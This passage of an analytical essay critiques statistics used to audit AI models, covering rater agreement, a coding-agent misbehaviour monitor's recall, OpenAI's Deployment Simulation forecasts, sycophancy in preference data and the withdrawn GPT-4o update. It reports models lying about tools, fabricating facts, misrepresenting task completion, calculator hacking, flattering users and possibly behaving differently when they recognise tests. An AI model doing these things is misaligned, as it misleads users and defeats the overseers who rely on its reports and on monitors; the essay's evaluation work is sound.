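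The 6% is a share of all the answers reviewed, while the 24% is a share of only those that CriticGPT had criticised, so the figures don't show that CriticGPT uncovered four times as many errors. If CriticGPT had criticised a quarter of the answers, the 24% would equal 6% of all the answers reviewed. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT had invented.

A second reviewer with the same weaknesses as the first will overturn too few verdicts. When the two raters in the example approve the same 60 wrong outputs, the overturn rate is zero. A developer could also lower the rate by showing the second reviewer the first verdict, using colleagues who are reluctant to contradict each other, or counting only reversals that it considers serious. The share of work that gets a second review can't replace the overturn rate, because it doesn't show what the reviews found. In the CriticGPT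 project, for example, more experienced staff reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

### Time per item

The time raters spend on each item can show that they could not have checked the answer. The annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, spent about three minutes on each comparison, while GDPval's professionals took more than an hour. Three minutes may be enough to check a short email but probably not a financial model.

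Raters can spend a long time on a review and still miss errors. OpenAI's contractors missed planted bugs despite their 50 minutes, and Wen and colleagues' programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's code while approving more of its errors. Average review time is also easy to inflate, because the timer keeps running during breaks and a few very long reviews can offset hundreds of ten-second approvals. The median time and the times for the fastest tenth of verdicts, broken down by answer length, would be harder to inflate. If answers doubled in length between releases and reviewing time stayed the same, raters would probably be skimming.

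### The factuality grader that matched humans on 75% of claims

Developers also publish statistics about automated graders, and these need the same scrutiny. The grader used to check GPT-5's factuality agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, which made OpenAI confident in the grader.

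That may well be right, since the grader had web access and OpenAI's contractors had already done worse than models at finding bugs. But OpenAI was checking its own grader, and it doesn't mention hiding which verdicts were the grader's. A reviewer who knows this may favour the grader, particularly if it explains its verdict fluently and the person gave only a mark. Expert re-grading avoids this bias because the third judge doesn't know who gave which verdict.

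That judge should also see a random sample of the claims on which the grader and the person agreed, since both may have accepted the same errors. If 4% of the agreed claims were wrongly marked as true, these errors would make up 3% of all claims.

An error of that size would matter because the rates measured with this grader are low. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, compared with 12.7% for o3. The 75% agreement could hold for gpt-5-thinking's ordinary claims only if people rejected at least 20% of the claims the grader accepted, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that the grader found more errors than people did. The checked claims were probably more contentious than average, so the grader may be more accurate in ordinary use than 75% suggests, but nobody can tell by how much. If the grader makes similar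 mistakes on both models, the fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more believable than either rate.

### The monitor with 97.6% recall

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the monitor that checks the company's coding agents for misbehaviour. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI took 21 real internal transcripts that it had labelled as level 3 and ran the monitor on each ten times. The monitor rated them at level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time.

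The percentage implies about 205 successes in 210 runs, but those runs cover only 21 cases, and running the monitor ten times on one transcript mostly measures its consistency. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 cases every time, its true recall could be as low as 87%, because a monitor with that recall has about a 5% chance of catching 21 independent cases in a row. That calculation also assumes the cases are a random sample of severe misbehaviour. They are more likely to be cases that someone had already found, as with the deception monitor for GPT-5. OpenAI also acknowledges this limit in a test of its AI code reviewer.

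Recall was much lower on harder cases. OpenAI labelled another 63 transcripts as borderline level 3, and the monitor rated 69% of these level 3 or higher. Combining the two groups gives a recall of about 76%. That figure understates recall if many of the borderline cases were really level 2, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on which cases the labeller counts as level 3. A developer could raise its reported recall on severe cases by moving the difficult ones to the borderline group.

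OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle new kinds of misbehaviour by removing the description of a known category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review levels 3 and 4, so most new kinds of serious misbehaviour might not reach them. The company is developing further checks for unusual cases at lower levels. It deserves credit for publishing this result, since the 97.6% figure alone would have left a much better impression. In September 2026, OpenAI added a related warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

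### A minimum disclosure for each release

A developer could publish the following table with every release. The figures are invented but consistent with one another. The developer should give counts as well as percentages, so readers can see when an impressive percentage comes from 21 cases.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Products, dates, number of outputs and share of all traffic covered | 3,000 random outputs from chat and coding, 1–28 September, covering 82% of traffic |
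| Verdicts against reference grades | Approvals and rejections, separately for correct and wrong outputs, by task difficulty | Correct: 2,430 approved, 270 rejected. Wrong: 120 approved, 180 rejected |
| Resulting rates | False approval rate and misled rate, with margins | 40% (±5.5 points) and 4.0% (±0.7) |
| Agreement between raters | All four counts, the treatment of ties, and kappa | 600 outputs: both approved 475, both rejected 55, each alone approved 35. Agreement 88%, kappa 0.54 |
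| Planted errors | Source of the errors, number caught, and number of correct answers rejected | 200 unedited errors from earlier audits: 118 caught. 200 correct answers: 21 rejected |
| Second review | How the developer chose the outputs, what the reviewer knew, and number overturned | 500 random approvals, reviewed by experts who did not know the first verdict: 24 overturned |
| Time per item | Median and fastest tenth, by answer length | Long answers: median 9 minutes, fastest tenth under 2 minutes |
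| Exclusions | Raters and verdicts removed, and the effect on the rates | 4% of verdicts removed. False approval rate with them: 42% |
| Automated grader | Errors caught and false alarms on the same sample, and who settled disputes | 210 of 300 wrong outputs caught, 54 of 2,700 correct ones flagged. Blind third judge |

In this example, 88% agreement looks good, yet raters approved 40% of the wrong answers. The counts in the second row are the most valuable because both rates can be calculated directly from them, but they are also the most expensive because experts must grade the whole sample. A developer unwilling to pay for that could begin with planted errors and blind second reviews, which need only a few hundred expert judgements. Outsiders still couldn't verify the counts unless the developer also released the underlying judgements.

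## Comparing models before and after a release

If developers published those figures with every release, readers would compare each model with the one before. But the misled rate can fall even if the model hasn't improved, because the users, their requests, the connected tools, the system prompt and the graders may all have changed at around the same time.

A change in what people ask can change the overall rate at which a model misleads evaluators. Suppose a model misleads them in 2% of coding conversations and 8% of conversations about personal problems. If coding makes up 80% of traffic and personal problems the rest, the overall rate is 3.2%. If coding's share falls to 60% after a release, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, even if the rate for each kind of conversation stays the same. A better model may also attract harder tasks and so look worse than it is.

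### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's decline

Giving both models the same prompts solves part of the problem of comparing them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 this way. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and many people took the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

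The first version of Chen and colleagues' study tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, added 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30. On these harder numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues later added composites but drew them at random, and about 82% of composites in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. These easy cases may account for much of the March version's 84% accuracy.

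The grading rule mattered even more for code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's share was 70%, higher than the earlier version's 52%. Both results are useful, because the first applies to software that runs the output automatically and the second to people who copy the code by hand. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

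The study also measured how much each version's answers varied at random, which any comparison of releases should do. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of opinion questions in June than in March. When the researchers asked each version the same questions twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers changed.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI now applies the same-prompt idea to real conversations. It calls the method Deployment Simulation and describes it in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and in the paper by Williams and colleagues that supplied the GPT-5.4 counts. It has five steps:

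1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. The team fixes a grading prompt for each category and grades the answers. The resulting rates are the forecast.
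5. After release, the team grades real traffic with the same prompts and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

Models rarely recognise real conversations as tests, which is another advantage over written tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. A new model that behaves well only when it notices a test could therefore look like an improvement on a traditional test, but would be less likely to in real conversations.

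### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, correctly predicted 7. The simulations were wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. They predicted that its rate would fall by a third, but it rose by two-thirds.

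That comparison is slightly unfair to the difficult prompts. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not indicate either direction. Without those three cases, the simulations score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10.

Selecting the large changes afterwards also makes any forecast look more accurate than it would be in practice, because nobody deciding on a release knows which rates will change. A more useful measure is how often forecasts of large changes came true. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, the simulations forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 in rates of disallowed content. Ten went in the predicted direction, and seven were at least that large. A forecast of a large increase is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't replace measuring the actual rate.

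The simulation's forecasts of exact rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. These figures make the forecasts look better than they are, because some categories are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as a forecast, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

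The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. OpenAI's simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the graders found 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate. The method did better at recognising this behaviour when it was new. In a retrospective test, the automated audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

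To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own past conversations. The prompts and the model were the same as in production, so any large gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main cause of the biggest errors, and without its effect the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating answers differed from the production version, and has since fixed this.

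The drift described earlier would be a problem even with a perfect simulation, because rates in the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. Releases made more difference than drift only among the largest quarter of changes. Anyone comparing the last week before a release with the first week after it could easily mistake drift for progress.

### What the preregistration adds

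Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, scoring rule, statistical tests and measurement period (7 to 21 days after release). Readers can therefore compare the results at each stage of the revisions described earlier.

| Stage | Closer than "no change" | p | Closer than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
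| 20 April, improved simulation, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues report that only the first row contains forecasts made before the release, and that neither of its comparisons is statistically significant. The second row is still a fair test if nobody had looked at the outcomes, although GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then. Both corrections in the last row made the rival forecasts stronger. One fixed a mistyped rate for fabricated facts in GPT-5.2, and the other an error in the estimates from difficult prompts. The researchers therefore say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

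OpenAI held the production data throughout, so readers have to trust that nobody on the team looked at it before 21 April. Having an outside auditor hold the data until the forecasts were final would remove the need for that trust.

### What changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

The same study used the same graders for two releases, so their rates can be compared. Here are the measured rates for honesty-related categories, with the forecasts between those of the two releases.

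| Flags per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
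| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, from 65.0 to 206.8. Chance can't explain a change of that size in samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations. A change in users' requests probably can't either, because GPT-5.4 reached almost the same rate, 198.2, when it answered requests that people had sent to GPT-5.2. The most likely cause is therefore the model, though its tools may have changed too. The grader also reads the model's reasoning, so it will flag a model more often if the model writes more openly about an invented result.

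This was the simulation's best forecast. One of its worst was for fabricated facts, where it predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would be less than half of GPT-5.2's, but the measured rate rose by a fifth. Overall, the table gives no sign that GPT-5.4 was more honest than GPT-5.2. If no turn fell into two categories, the total rose by about 19%.

In simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI reported that some rates were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. Fabricated facts appeared to rise again, but OpenAI suspected that the cause was its de-identification software, which removes personal details before anyone analyses a conversation. For example, if the software removed a name or number that the user had supplied, the model might seem to have invented it. OpenAI thought that these false alarms might affect the two models differently, in which case giving both models the same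 prompts would not cancel them out.

The size of an improvement can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so it had more chances to get one wrong. Someone who relies on the whole answer would probably care more about the second figure.

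OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) improved the comparison for disallowed content by simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, rather than comparing a simulation of the new model with real traffic from the old one. Simulation errors that affect both models equally therefore cancel out. OpenAI also checked the GPT-5.5 simulation against that model's real traffic and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. Two differences between the models were significant at the 10% level: sexual content rose by about 40%, and harmful responses on mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories, so one false alarm in ten categories would be unsurprising.

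Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended and lied to them more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

In the system card, OpenAI did not check the forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check infeasible, and it promised to prioritize checks in future. Improving the method was reasonable, but the forecasts are much less useful to outsiders without the fifth step. A developer that changes its measuring tools, including graders, should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one release. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

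### How many outputs a comparison needs

OpenAI's automated graders can read hundreds of thousands of answers, but experts can't. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many independent outputs from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

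| Change to detect | Needed per model |
|---|---|
| 4.8% to 2.1%, the fall in deception flags from o3 to gpt-5-thinking | About 700 outputs |
| 2.1% to 1.6%, a possible further fall | About 11,400 outputs |
| 0.065% to 0.207%, the rise in lying about tools | About 10,600 outputs |
| Misled rate from 4.0% to 4.8%, as in the worked example at the start | About 10,300 outputs |
| False approval rate from 40% to 60%, in the same example | About 95 wrong outputs |

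The last two rows describe the same training run. With error rates of 10% before training and 8% after, auditors would need about 950 outputs from the first version and 1,200 from the second to find 95 wrong outputs from each. An audit of that size could show that errors had become harder to spot, but it would probably miss the rise in the misled rate. Auditors who can get only a few thousand expert grades should therefore plan the comparison around the false approval rate.

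Giving both models the same prompts also reduces the number needed, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In the worked example, suppose 3% of prompts lead to a misleading answer from both versions. The auditor could then detect the rise from 4.0% to 4.8% with about 3,400 prompts, or 6,800 outputs, instead of more than 20,000 outputs. The reduction is smaller if the two models fail on different prompts, and experts' mistakes increase the number needed.

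### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Developers can also compare models fairly with an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users the new model while others keep the old one. The two groups are similar and use the product at the same time, so a difference in their ratings most likely comes from the model. OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but had to withdraw the update within days.

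The users in the test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

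OpenAI finished rolling out the new model on Friday, 25 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Anyone who compared that week's average with the previous week's would have been mixing results from the new model under two system prompts with results from the old model.

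OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

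The A/B test also used thumbs ratings as a measure. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, which then looks like an improvement in a test based on the same ratings, even with random assignment. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B results look good.

This is the clearest public case of user approval and expert judgement conflicting at a release, but it can't be used to calculate a false approval rate. OpenAI did not publish the A/B figures, and the testers gave general impressions instead of grading the answers users had approved. Flattery can also be unwelcome without containing a false statement.

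### A design that would test for misleading

Deployment Simulation produces two models' answers to the same realistic prompts, which is about half of what an audit of misleading answers needs. No user sees the simulated answers, so an auditor would have to collect verdicts on them from both users and experts, then compare the two.

The auditor could draw equal numbers of conversation openings from each model's traffic, because most openings contain earlier answers from the model in use at the time, and a model may do better when it continues its own conversation. Both models should get the same tools and system prompt if the audit compares the models themselves, but each should get its own if the audit compares the products.

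The same pool of evaluators and the same pool of experts would then judge both models' answers during the same weeks, blind, as in any expert re-grading. For each prompt, an evaluator would see one model's answer, chosen at random, while the experts would grade both. If either group is unusually strict or tired, this affects both models alike. The comparison also doesn't rely on the models' written reasoning, which matters when a newer model's reasoning reveals less.

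The most informative prompts are the ones on which both models make the same mistake. If evaluators approve the new model's version of the mistake more often, this can't be because training first removed the errors that were easiest to spot. These matching pairs of errors are scarce, though. If both models are wrong on 6% of prompts and make the same mistake in half of those cases, the auditor would need about 3,200 prompts to find 95 pairs.

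Comparing two released models this way would show whether errors had become more convincing, but not whether training for human approval was the cause, since new releases differ in many other ways. To identify the cause, the auditor needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The best pair would be saved just before and just after the training on preference data, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

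Commercial training may not have such a clear dividing point. OpenAI says it rewards answers in the same stage for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In that case, the developer could train a second copy of the model the same way but without the rewards based on human approval. OpenAI already tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may have some suitable copies. But the GPT-4o changes looked harmless individually, so the developer should make the comparison by removing the approval rewards from the final combination, not just by adding them to an older model.

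## Giving researchers preference data and conversation logs

Training a second copy of a model without the approval rewards is expensive, and only the developer can do it. A cheaper way to look for the cause is to examine the human judgements used in training. If raters often preferred wrong answers to right ones, and the wrong answers they chose tended to be longer, more confident or more flattering, then training rewarded persuasive errors. Researchers can't learn this by re-grading a released model's outputs, because the outputs don't show which answers raters preferred during training.

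### Estimating what raters rewarded

Researchers would draw a random sample of comparisons and have experts grade both answers without knowing which one the rater preferred. Suppose that one answer is right and the other wrong in 400 of 1,000 comparisons, and that raters preferred the wrong one in 120 of those 400, or 30% (±4.5 points). This is not a false approval rate, because a rater who has to pick one of two answers may dislike both.

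A regression can then estimate what attracted the raters. It uses the reward model's formula from the start, but replaces the gap between two scores with a sum of named features:

log(odds that the rater prefers A) = b₁ × correctness + b₂ × length + b₃ × confidence + b₄ × flattery

Each feature is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each b measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice when the other features are the same. Suppose the 400 comparisons split evenly by length, and the researchers leave out confidence and flattery to simplify the arithmetic.

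| Comparisons with one correct answer | Number | Rater chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is longer | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| The wrong answer is longer | 200 | 120 (60%) |

The two effects add in the first row, so b₁ + b₂ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. They oppose each other in the second, so b₁ − b₂ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. That gives b₁ = 0.90 for correctness and b₂ = 0.49 for length, with a margin of about 0.22 on the length effect. Raters would choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length 71% of the time, and the longer of two equally correct answers 62% of the time.

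The regression needs the expert grades because longer answers may be correct more often, in which case length would predict preference even if raters ignored it. Researchers should also estimate the length effect separately for pairs of wrong answers and pairs of right ones. If length helps wrong answers more, it may be making their errors harder to notice. The regression would still show only a correlation, because long answers may differ from short ones in ways that nobody recorded. Rewriting the answers, as described earlier, would be a better test of whether length affects preference.

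### Sycophancy in open preference data

This approach goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. However, truthfulness was labelled by GPT-4, so any falsehood it failed to detect would have counted as true.

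Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the misconception. The preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeable reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeable reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive answers. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to Claude 2's preference model.

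Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

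| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is the most important exception, since its voters strongly preferred agreement even with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators did not. The choice of judges and their instructions evidently makes a large difference, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence about another company's raters. For the main grading, the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rather than experts to judge both the claims and the answers, after finding that their grader agreed with people on about 92% of 398 test items. The gaps are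 also raw differences, so some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for longer answers.

Finding a bias in preference data doesn't prove that the bias changed the model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues' *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models with published intermediate versions. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by another 11.7 in a later stage that rewarded checkable answers.

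This weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Human approval may still contribute, because the example answers may have come from older models that had been trained on preferences. The three models also learned directly from fixed pairs of answers, whereas the method described at the start optimises against a reward model, which gives the trained model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Still, an auditor who received only a developer's preference data could miss the main source of the problem and should ask for the supervised examples too.

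### The Llama 4 comparisons and other public votes

In April 2025, users questioned the Chatbot Arena results of Meta's new model, Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the site, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, both answers and the votes (The Decoder, 2025).

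The same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at LMArena published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a regression on the platform's votes. It extended a method that LMSYS (2024) had used to separate the effect of style from a model's strength. Length had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), compared with 0.029 each for headings and a very positive tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the researchers adjusted for style and tone, Meta's experimental model fell in the rankings and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

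The regression had no variable for correctness, so it can't show whether the long, cheerful answers won undeservedly. To find out, researchers would mainly need to add expert grades to the released comparisons. The 2,000 pairs contain 4,000 answers, somewhat more than the EBU's journalists graded. LMArena has since released a far larger set of 140,000 conversations, described in its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

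Votes on AI search tools are more direct evidence that presentation can win undeserved trust. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers with citations. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations predicted preference with a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones with a coefficient of 0.273. Users apparently gave answers credit for having citations without opening them. A claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, so these results don't show how often wrong answers won.

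Two other projects, *BigCodeArena* (2025) on programming and *SciArena* (2025) on questions about scientific literature, had experts or researchers check users' votes. The results are fairly reassuring about the voters, but the checks were not designed to find persuasive errors.

| Dataset | Who checked the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | Three experts, 100 comparisons | Agreed with users on 68%, excluding ties |
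| *BigCodeArena* | Two experts, 470 conversations | Agreed with users on 80.4% and 86.0%, and with each other on 83.2% |
| *SciArena* | Three of its authors, 133 votes | Judged 9.0% of votes incorrect and 17.3% debatable |

The programming experts ran the code, but they had at most ten minutes per comparison and recorded which answer they preferred, not which was correct. If both answers had hidden bugs, nobody would have noted it. SciArena judged whether a vote was reasonable, which is closer to a reference grade. With only 133 votes, though, the 9.0% could be from about 4% to 14%.

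Many comparisons have no correct side. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations in which only 12 answers contained factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. If only a quarter of comparisons involve checkable facts, researchers need about four times as many comparisons to fit the regression above. Medicine has more to check, but preferences there are a worse guide to quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities.

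### What only a developer's data would add

Voters on a public site are volunteers who may not read both answers, a problem that *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges in the French government's open dataset. A developer's paid raters have instructions and sometimes an hour per task. Public sites also usually compare models from two different companies, while a developer often compares two answers from the same model, which may differ in subtler ways. HH-RLHF is a developer's dataset, but it dates from 2022, when models made cruder mistakes.

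The most useful missing information is which released model each judgement helped to train. A researcher with internal data could find this out, along with which comparisons the developer discarded and how long each rater took. The reward model's scores would also be useful, because the model can be easier to fool than the raters it imitates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that four reward models trained on open data differed markedly from people in how they judged long, vague or jargon-filled answers, and favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did. If a developer's raters usually reject a persuasive error but its reward model scores it highly, hiring better raters won't solve the problem.

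Developers should also give researchers the user feedback they train on. None of these datasets include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used in the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Logs record what people actually ask, which preference data collected from raters may not. In June 2026 OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of its logs. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT models if they explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer the last turn of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic.

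The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the last. In a version of the test with three models, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better and were right in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations.

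The much larger errors for agent work came from six categories, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools and false claims to have finished a task. These four matter most for misleading evaluators. WildChat's conversations are short, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. The 37-fold gap probably reflects a few very poor predictions, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6.

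Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, that average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public dataset allows the same test across companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers, and the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. But the results could be checked against private rates only for OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict other companies' traffic less well. OpenAI's publication of the errors is useful, and other developers could validate a public dataset in the same way without releasing any conversations.

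### Protecting the people in the logs

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and most do not expect a researcher to read these conversations. Preference data can raise the same problem when the prompts come from real users. Four approaches reduce this privacy risk, but they also limit the research somewhat.

Asking users for consent is the simplest way to give researchers conversation logs. Researchers can publish the resulting dataset and others can check it, but people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. A developer could limit this bias by inviting a random sample of users and publishing how often they declined for each topic, though the sample would still miss whatever people kept private.

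De-identification allows wider sharing, but an unusual medical history or a description of a small workplace can identify someone even after their name is removed. Removing more detail lowers that risk but makes grading harder, as it may have done in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 simulation. For instance, an expert can't check a drug dose if the software has removed the patient's age.

Approved researchers can read the records in a secure room or on a locked-down remote computer but cannot copy them, and someone checks their results before releasing them. This suits expert re-grading, since the experts see whole conversations. Results are harder to reproduce, because critics would need the same access. A developer that does the final check should be able to remove personal details but not unfavourable findings, so an independent reviewer would be a better choice.

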